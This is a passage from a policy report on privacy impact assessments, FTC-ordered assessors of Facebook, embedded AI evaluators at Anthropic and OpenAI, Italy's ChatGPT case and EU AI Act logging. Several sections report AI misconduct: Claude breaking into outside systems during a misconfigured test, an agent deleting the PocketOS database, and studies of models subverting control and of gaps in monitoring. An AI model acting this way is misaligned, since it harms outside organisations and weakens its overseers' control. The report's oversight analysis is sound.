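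The Court of Appeal reversed the result in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It held that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the scanning violated the right to private life. The force had written its assessment assuming there was no violation, so it had failed to assess the risks properly or plan measures against them.

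An assessment can thus cover every heading and still be wrong about the most important point. The court corrected this mistake only more than two and a half years after the December 2017 deployment that Bridges first complained about. Most companies will never face such a case, because few people have the time and money to bring one and most assessments stay private.

Keeping assessments private also makes it hard to tell how good the average one is. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and found a shortage of empirical evidence on how widely organisations use these assessments and how well they work. There is no reliable estimate of how often an assessment leads a company to change a product. The Dutch case became public because a government chose to publish it, and the My AI case because a regulator chose to investigate, so neither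 is likely to be typical.

### A common form and fewer national lists

European regulators are trying to make assessments more uniform. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) asks for the companies involved, including subcontractors, and a systematic description of the data, the purposes and the technical means. The EDPB took comments until 9 June 2026. National authorities are to adopt the final version as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it.

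Such a form would probably have helped with Snap's early versions, because an empty box makes a missing storage period easier to notice. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) gives its aim as helping organisations structure, harmonise and evidence their reporting. But a company can fill in a box with a claim that nobody has tested. The Dutch investigators had to run the software to learn that "Neither" did not mean what Microsoft had said it meant.

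The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 35, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the EDPB would have to draw up EU-wide lists of operations that do and do not require an assessment, along with a template and a method. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcome common rules but want the EDPB in charge of them. The member states were still negotiating the text in late May, when they received the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

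The list of exempt operations could have the greatest effect, because a company whose processing was on it would not have to write an assessment. Even a poor assessment gave the ICO something to demand from Snap and compare with the product.

### Assessing an AI system's logs before release

These cases therefore only partly support the premise that assessment before launch catches problems. Privacy Company found serious faults in Office, and Microsoft corrected many of them, but the software was already in use. Snap did write an assessment before launching My AI, but neither the first version nor the second led it to plan specific protection for children. The Microsoft assessment had the better result, and in that case outsiders ran the product, a customer could refuse to use it, and someone tested the corrections. Snap described and rated its own product, and its assessment mainly documented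 a decision to launch.

Logs are better suited to this kind of testing than most privacy risks. Testing a log doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do wrong, whereas a reviewer could hardly have foreseen the chain of faults behind the PocketOS deletion. The tester only has to give the agent scripted tasks, record its network traffic separately, and check whether every tool call and approval appears in the log. The Dutch laboratory did much the same with Windows. Its dependence on Microsoft's viewer suggests that an AI law should require logs in a format that testers can read with their own tools.

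An explanation capability is much harder to assess in this way. Network traffic gives a tester an independent record of what an agent did, but there is no comparable record of why. A developer could describe its explanation tool at length, rate the remaining risk as "medium" and satisfy a regulator that checks for completeness. Until researchers agree on a test that an explanation can fail, assessments of explanation tools will probably resemble Snap's more than the Dutch government's.

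Legislators could avoid the weakness in Article 36 by requiring developers to send every assessment to the regulator, whatever rating they give themselves. The law would also need to make developers responsible for testing and have an independent evaluator carry out the tests, because a company the size of PocketOS cannot pay for a laboratory and bargain over the results as a government with 300,000 workplaces can.

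One test before the first release would not be enough. Microsoft released new versions of Office and Windows twice a year, and SLM Rijk planned to keep commissioning new assessments. Snap began letting users send voice notes to My AI between the fourth and fifth versions of its impact assessment. An AI developer may change a model, its tools or its instructions more often than this, but once testers have written the scripted tasks, they can rerun them after each update with little extra work.

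## Outside assessors: Facebook under its 2012 order and AI companies in 2026

Whether an outside assessor finds faults depends on who chooses it, what it can inspect and whom it may tell. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has required outside privacy assessments of large technology companies since 2011. Facebook's assessor judged the company's privacy controls effective for a period in which Facebook executives learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused users' data. The FTC then wrote much stricter rules for Facebook's assessors. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors, though no law required it. The terms of these assessments share some weaknesses with Facebook's first arrangement.

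### From Google Buzz to Facebook

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so the FTC relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC alleged that Google used deceptive tactics and broke its own privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network, in 2010. A settlement announced in March 2011 required Google to set up a "comprehensive privacy program", the first such requirement in an FTC settlement, and to submit to independent privacy audits for 20 years.

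Google's programme drew on Privacy by Design, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Google-FTC Settlement Demonstrates the Privacy Risks of Generating Buzz*. Google had to get an initial assessment and then one every two years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz*.

Facebook accepted similar terms in an order that the FTC issued on 27 July 2012. A member of the public had urged the commission to fine Facebook as well. The FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek penalties for the original violations, but that Facebook could face them if it broke the order. The FTC thus gave a policy idea legal force without new legislation, because each company consented to duties and could be punished for breaching them.

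### What PwC found and what it missed

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's programme. In its report for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. CBS News reported that the version on the FTC's website was heavily redacted.

According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, the Cambridge Analytica data came from a third-party app whose users had agreed to share their information for "academic use". The app also collected data about their friends without the friends' knowledge. Estimates of the number of people affected later rose to 87 million. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified that the company's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the period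 that PwC examined.

CBS News could not tell from the report whether the company had informed PwC of the very large misuse of Facebook's data. If Facebook had not, PwC's method depended too much on what the company chose to volunteer. If Facebook had, PwC decided that the misuse did not affect its conclusion, which would be harder to defend.

According to correspondence that EPIC (2018) obtained from the FTC, Facebook's privacy programme consisted of nine "assertions", or general claims about how it protected data, supported by 61 controls, the procedures meant to make those claims true. PwC, the assessor, received documentation of the controls to examine. An assessor with this documentation can determine whether each control works as described, but is much less likely to notice a risk that none of the controls address.

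The FTC itself complained, in emails published by EPIC (2018), that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had handled the privacy effects of buying other companies, and it raised a similar concern about the 2017 report. The reply was that acquired products came under the same programme once Facebook integrated them into its services. The FTC did not announce that it was reopening its investigation of Facebook until March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica affair had become a public scandal and almost five years after Facebook's first assessment.

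### New rules for Facebook's assessor

In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, compared with 0.24% for Ireland's scraping fine. The FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what it shared with third parties. It also alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

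A federal court approved the deal in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put it into effect. Facebook still selects its assessor, but under much tighter conditions:

- A committee of independent directors and an FTC official must both approve the choice. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without a majority of that committee.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and hand over everything relevant that is not legally privileged.
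- No finding may rely primarily on management's assertions. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient.
- The assessor must give the FTC its documents within ten days of a request, and cannot withhold any as confidential or as trade secrets.

Facebook must also tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users. If this rule had applied when Facebook's executives learned about Cambridge Analytica, PwC would have heard about it around January 2016, more than a year before the end of its assessment period.

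The order also expands the settlement's Privacy by Design requirements. Facebook must review the privacy risks of any new or modified product that uses personal data before introducing it. For riskier products, it must write down the safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, with its reasons, and send the record to the assessor every quarter. This goes further than the GDPR's impact assessments, which outsiders seldom see. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties.

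Facebook neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, said the agreement would require "a fundamental shift" in how the company worked. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented. Chopra objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it created a paper trail. Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

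Chopra's objection applies to any law that requires records. The order makes it much harder for Facebook to hide a decision from its assessor, but the assessor cannot overrule it. Similarly, a complete log of an AI agent's actions would not make the agent safer unless someone could require changes.

There is some evidence that the new rules improved the assessments. In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in Facebook's programme. PwC's report for 2015 to 2017 was much more favourable. The proposal led to a dispute over the FTC's power to change the order, and the FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a commission decision on that question.

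### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks.

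Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

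The lack of a veto is an improvement. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under older terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company uses a veto, the public may never learn that the review existed.

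The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and they called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

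Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is good evidence for giving outsiders access to confidential material. However, Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had also written. They could compare the company's two accounts, but they did not check either against its logs. The FTC's 2020 order would not let Facebook's assessor base a finding primarily on Facebook's own accounts.

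METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

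The redactions force readers to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called a figure above two plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

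Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued a month before the team started that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had also disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is more serious because Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor and Facebook cannot remove its assessor without the consent of its independent directors. Social ties are a reason for caution, but PwC had the formal independence of an accounting firm and still missed Cambridge Analytica.

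### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company, each on a different task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether models try to subvert human control while OpenAI's staff are using them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can see records of the model's attempts at tasks and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat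 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the six-week project in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning traces and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI decides whether to give them more, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, can request redactions and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

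Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Von Arx believed that only two could really talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

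The rule about employees is a serious restriction because an employee who knows that a system goes unrecorded may be the quickest source of that information, but may not want managers to know who revealed it. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose the refusal.

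| | Facebook's assessor since 2020 | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Facebook | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace; its criteria say evaluators should not depend on it financially | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who picks | Facebook, with approval from independent directors and the FTC | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
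| What the assessor can inspect | All relevant material that is not legally privileged | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| Who can publish | The assessment goes to the FTC and the Justice Department | METR, with redactions but no veto | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Legal basis | An order lasting 20 years | A voluntary commitment | A six-week agreement |

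The AI assessors can tell the public more than PwC's redacted report did, and they can disclose when a redaction affects their conclusions. But Facebook's current assessor has stronger rights to information and reports to an authority that can act on its findings. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. An AI law could combine these advantages by letting assessors publish their findings, with trade secrets redacted to protect them from competitors, and requiring them to give the regulator an unredacted copy.

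### Finding logs that are missing

None of these arrangements is mainly about whether logs are complete. Under the 2012 order, PwC could have confirmed that a logging control on Facebook's list was working, but it would probably have missed a system that the list omitted. The assessor under the 2020 order is better placed because it must gather facts independently, take samples and look for gaps. It also receives incident reports, which it can compare with the company's records.

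Sampling works well if the sample comes from a full list of sessions. Suppose that a proportion *f* of an AI agent's sessions have incomplete logs and an assessor checks *n* sessions at random. The chance of finding at least one faulty log is

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If one session in 100 is faulty, checking 300 gives the assessor a 95% chance of finding a fault. If one in 10,000 is faulty, the assessor would have to check about 30,000 to have the same chance. But if the company compiles the list of sessions from its own logs, the sample cannot include sessions the company never recorded, however many the assessor checks.

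*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related problem at Anthropic. In several security tests, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought this could have happened and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

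Anthropic had kept these records but had not known that they belonged in the search. It discovered this while preparing material for METR, before METR had analysed any of it, so an assessor can be useful simply by asking for a complete set of records. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged for signs of internet access. The company found no further incidents of similar severity. An outside assessor could check this result by reading a random sample of the roughly 470 million transcripts that the scan did not flag.

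METR's team at Anthropic is probably the AI assessor best placed to find an unlogged session. If its access to internal tools allows, the team could run scripted tasks like those in the Dutch tests of Windows and check whether they appear in the company's records. It could also compare the list of systems that employees use with the list that Anthropic monitors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the coverage of a company's monitors as an example of a risk that outsiders cannot judge by testing the finished model.

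At OpenAI, METR can compare a model's recorded behaviour with the monitoring alerts to find misconduct that the monitors missed. But it can do this for only one training run, so the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI keeps equally good records of other runs. Transluce sees transcripts that OpenAI has made available, so it may notice a damaged or shortened transcript but would struggle to detect a missing one. Goodfire studies the inside of models, which is more relevant to explanations than to logs.

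Apollo depends on complete records the most. One of the claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this, but to support it Apollo needs to know that OpenAI recorded nearly all internal use. Otherwise, Apollo might find no attempts only because they happened in sessions that weren't logged.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. This is a strong argument against expecting an assessor to certify that a model is safe. It is weaker against checks on logs. If a developer claims to record every tool call by every agent, an assessor can disprove the claim by running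 a test task and finding calls missing from the log.

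## ChatGPT before the Italian data protection authority

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It did not need OpenAI's consent, unlike METR and the other outside assessors, who work inside AI companies on terms the companies accepted. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and made changes within a month to bring it back. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, partly under Article 25, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

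If Article 25 already required frontier developers to build in logs and explanations, a new law would be largely redundant. The Italian case is a good test of whether the article requires this, because the regulator applied it to a frontier model of its day.

### From a software bug to an emergency order

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI used its log files to identify the people whose data might have leaked, including 440 in Italy, according to the decision that imposed the fine, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

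The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation that covered much more than the bug. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order raised four concerns: OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training models on that data, produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages.

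On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which fall into six groups.

| Subject | What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A notice about training and the logic of the processing, for users and non-users | Published a notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Legal basis for training | Consent or legitimate interest instead of a contract | Chose legitimate interest |
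| Right to object | Online tools for refusing the use of one's data in training | Provided forms |
| False statements | A tool for correcting data, or deleting them if correction was impossible | Took requests by email or form while it researched correction |
| Age | An immediate age gate, then a plan for real checks | Asked for a date of birth; later hired Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card |
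| Publicity | A media campaign agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreement |

Under the GDPR, legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* records that the authority let the service return.

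The order changed a product faster than any of the fines against Meta did, probably because OpenAI lost the Italian market until it complied. It also covered the public sign-up process and the use of training data, both of which a regulator can describe without understanding how the model works. But the changes were uneven, since a date-of-birth question stops only children who answer honestly, and OpenAI still had no reliable way to correct what its models had learned about a person.

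### How privacy law reached the model

The GDPR regulates the handling of personal data, not AI models as such. The Garante could act because OpenAI handled personal data in training, in conversations with users, and in ChatGPT's answers about real people.

More than 99% of the material for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI told the Garante that it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data but could not remove all personal information in advance, because a model needs some of it to learn how language works and to answer questions. The case therefore potentially concerned everyone in Italy with personal information on the web, as well as the 1.8 million people there who used ChatGPT each month.

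The Garante had a more familiar basis for acting on the conversations, since any online service that stores what its users write has similar duties. OpenAI also used conversations to improve its models unless users objected. It said it first separated the conversations from users' accounts, filtered out identifiers and had people check the results.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model can make up plausible but false claims about a real person. OpenAI said it tried to correct such errors through further training and, if that failed, blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers. A European Data Protection Board task force concluded in May 2024 that warning users about errors was useful but did not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

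OpenAI also disputed when its duties began. It had launched ChatGPT from California as a free "research preview", and argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante held that the regulation applied from the launch on 30 November 2022, because OpenAI had chosen to offer the service worldwide. This is the better reading for a design-stage duty, because otherwise a developer could release a system first and comply only if it became popular.

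### When a model contains personal data

OpenAI told the Garante that its model was a set of numbers and code that predicts the next word, not a database. The GDPR covers the training data and the data that people exchange with the finished system. It also covers storing, copying and publishing the model itself, but only if the model's numbers contain personal data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission put this question to the EDPB, which answered in Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. The EDPB held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators must examine each case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely, given all the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use:

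1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training material directly from the model;
2. that a query would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for them.

Suppose a model was trained on an internet forum, and a user who types the first line of an old post gets back the rest, including the writer's home address. If this is reasonably likely, the model is not anonymous. A model open to the public requires more caution than one that only a company's employees can use, because more people can try to extract data from it.

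The opinion also says that at the design stage developers can choose sources carefully, remove or pseudonymise personal data before training, and use training methods that reduce memorisation. One such method, differential privacy, adds statistical noise to limit the influence of any one person's data on the model. Developers can also filter answers and test the model against known attacks, including attempts to make it repeat its training material or to find out whether it was trained on a particular person's data.

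Developers also need to document these measures. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. The required records cover how the developer built and tested the model, not what the model does afterwards. The EDPB called data protection by design an essential safeguard but excluded a full analysis of Article 25 from its opinion.

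If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, restrict the processing or, if proportionate, order the developer to delete the training data or even the model. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, though it still covers any personal data in conversations. Better privacy engineering therefore leaves regulators with less power over the model. That is a sensible result for a privacy law, but it makes the GDPR a poor basis for regulating frontier models in general.

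### The fine and its annulment

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, describes the fine as the first against a generative AI developer under the EU's data protection rules. It had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show a legal basis for training before launch, giving people too little information, and not checking ages;
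- €5.68 million for running the publicity campaign without the Garante's agreement;
- €320,000 for reporting the March data breach to Ireland's regulator but not to Italy's.

The Article 25 breach was the lack of age checks, and the Garante did not fine it separately. It considered the lack of transparency the most serious breach in the €9 million group. More than a third of the total fine was for a mishandled publicity campaign, so the total is a poor measure of the penalty for bad design. But the whole fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, a much larger share than Meta's scraping fine was of its revenue.

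The Garante left two of the hardest questions to the Irish data protection authority, because it regarded both as ongoing matters and the Irish authority had by then become OpenAI's lead regulator. The questions were whether legitimate interest can justify training on data from the web and whether ChatGPT's false statements breach the accuracy principle.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante then took the decision off its website, which made it harder for other developers to learn from it.

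On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante lacked the competence to make it. The Irish authority, which is also Meta's lead regulator, had become OpenAI's on 15 February 2024, when it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges 20 days earlier. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland once the Irish authority took over, as other national authorities had done with theirs. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, but the court found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently.

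The court did not examine the other nine grounds, which included OpenAI's challenge to the Article 25 finding. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga find the court's reasoning unpersuasive (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). They fear that Ireland may have no power over conduct that predates OpenAI's base there, in which case no regulator could act, according to PPC Land (*How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026). The court's reasoning favours the law firm's view, since the court held that the pending case should have continued in Ireland, but it cannot bind the Irish regulator. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation.

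After the annulment, foreign developers can improve their chances of avoiding a fine by opening a genuine EU office before the regulator reaches a final decision. PPC Land also reports that a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million GDPR fine in the same month. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent. An AI law could avoid the problem in the Italian case by stating which authority keeps a case if a company moves.

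### Could Article 25 already require logs and explanations?

The best argument that it could starts with accountability, the duty to be able to prove compliance, which was also the basis for Meta's €17 million fine. The Garante said this duty includes keeping evidence for later inspections. It found that OpenAI had breached the duty because the company's first draft assessment of its legal basis was dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

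A controller needs more evidence when its AI agent can open a user's email and files. It must be able to show that the agent used the data only for proper purposes and did not disclose them to the wrong people. It can hardly do this without a record of what the agent opened and where it sent the contents. A log is then an "appropriate" measure, and Article 25 requires the controller to plan for it from the start. The Garante had already ordered the city of Rome to add logs to its parking system.

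This argument is persuasive for access to personal data, but the measures in Article 25 must implement data protection principles and protect people from the risks of processing personal data. A regulator could use the article to demand something like the access log of a police database, but would find it much harder to demand a record of every command an agent runs. Keeping records can also conflict with the principle of data minimisation, which limits how much a controller may keep. This conflict became acute when a US court ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT conversations.

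Even if almost every agent works for an identifiable user, and so always handles personal data, not every danger from its work is a data protection risk. In its reasoning on age checks, the Garante had to connect its concern about children to a rule on data before it could apply Article 25. When it brought the charges, it worried that children would receive unsuitable answers. Its final decision relied mainly on OpenAI's terms, which required parental permission for teenagers. Without age checks, OpenAI could not show that it had a valid contract with them, and that contract was its legal basis for handling their data.

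The case for explanations is weaker. The Garante made OpenAI publish the logic of its processing, but a general notice about how ChatGPT works does not explain why it gave a particular answer. The design measures in the EDPB's opinion reduce the risk that a model reveals personal data, but none requires the developer to find the cause of an output. Accuracy seems a more promising basis, because a developer that knew why its model had generated a false criminal accusation might be able to correct the error. But OpenAI's fallback was to block the person's information, which stops the false statement without identifying its cause. Article 25's state-of-the-art limit is also an obstacle while no reliable explanation tool exists.

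Privacy law can therefore cover a chatbot's transparency, accuracy, age checks and legal basis for processing data. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante has also fined the company behind Character.AI, another chatbot, €158,000 over data protection and the protection of minors. In Britain, the ICO used the same kind of law to examine Snap's My AI.

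The GDPR does not cover an agent's damage to a computer system that contains no personal data. The PocketOS database held customers' bookings, so if the GDPR applied to it, the duty to protect personal data against accidental loss would cover the deletion. If the same agent had used the same token to erase a storage volume of engineering drawings, that duty would not apply, although the mistake would be the same. A law meant to cover both accidents would have to require logs of the agent's actions, whatever kind of data they affect.

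## The EU AI Act: logging for high-risk systems, documentation for frontier models

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, even if they handle no personal data. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring. Frontier models have no single purpose, and the Act mainly requires documentation for them. The PocketOS agent was doing routine programming, which is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 12 would not have required a log of the deletion.

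### Three purposes and one list of fields

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows how short Article 12 is. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially;
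2. helping the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it after sale;
3. helping the deployer to monitor it in use.

Article 12(3) lists exact fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Its log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An inspector could check this list as easily as the EU's list for police databases. Because the input is required only for matches, the operator does not have to keep images of everyone who walks past the camera. But if the system fails to recognise someone, the log may not contain that person's image.

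For every other high-risk system, the Act gives the reasons for logging but does not name the events.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This is an improvement on the police directive, which sets no minimum. But Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so the description of how a system should work may outlast the logs of what it did by more than nine years. Logs kept for only six months would not have helped the Finnish nurse, who asked in 1996 who had read her file in 1992 or earlier.

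A regulator can demand access to the logs that a provider of a high-risk system controls. People assessed by the system have no such right, although Article 86 entitles some of them to an explanation of a decision.

### What a hiring system would have to log

Suppose a logistics company buys software that scores job applications. The software scores 400 applications for a warehouse manager job, and the company interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants. A 52-year-old woman with long experience receives a low score and suspects age discrimination.

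This system is high-risk because the Act's Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, also uses hiring to illustrate how hard it can be to find out why an AI system made a decision and whether it treated someone unfairly.

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends an inference log, which records each time the system processes an input. Engineers can use it to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, to notice when results drift over time, and to monitor daily operation. The guide also recommends tracking versions of the training data, so that engineers can trace a fault to its source. Applied to the hiring software, the three purposes suggest at least four kinds of entry.

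| Event | Purpose of logging it | What Article 12 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The software scores an application | Identifying risks to applicants | Whether to keep the application, a reference to it or only the score |
| The provider updates the model or the scoring criteria | Identifying a substantial modification | Whether each score must be linked to a version |
| Scores for older applicants fall over several months | Monitoring after sale | Which characteristics to record and how often to compare them |
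| A recruiter accepts or overrides a score | Monitoring by the employer | Whether to record the recruiter's name and reason |

A careful provider would log all four, but a less careful one might record only the time and the score and argue that this was enough to detect drift. An investigator could then confirm that the woman had received a low score, but could not rerun her application on the version that produced it or check whether a recruiter had looked at it.

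Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, interpret Article 12 more strictly in *ComplianceAtlas*. They say logs must record the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. This is a good specification for an engineer, but Article 12 does not make any of these fields a general requirement. A provider that left out the operator's identity would have a reasonable defence.

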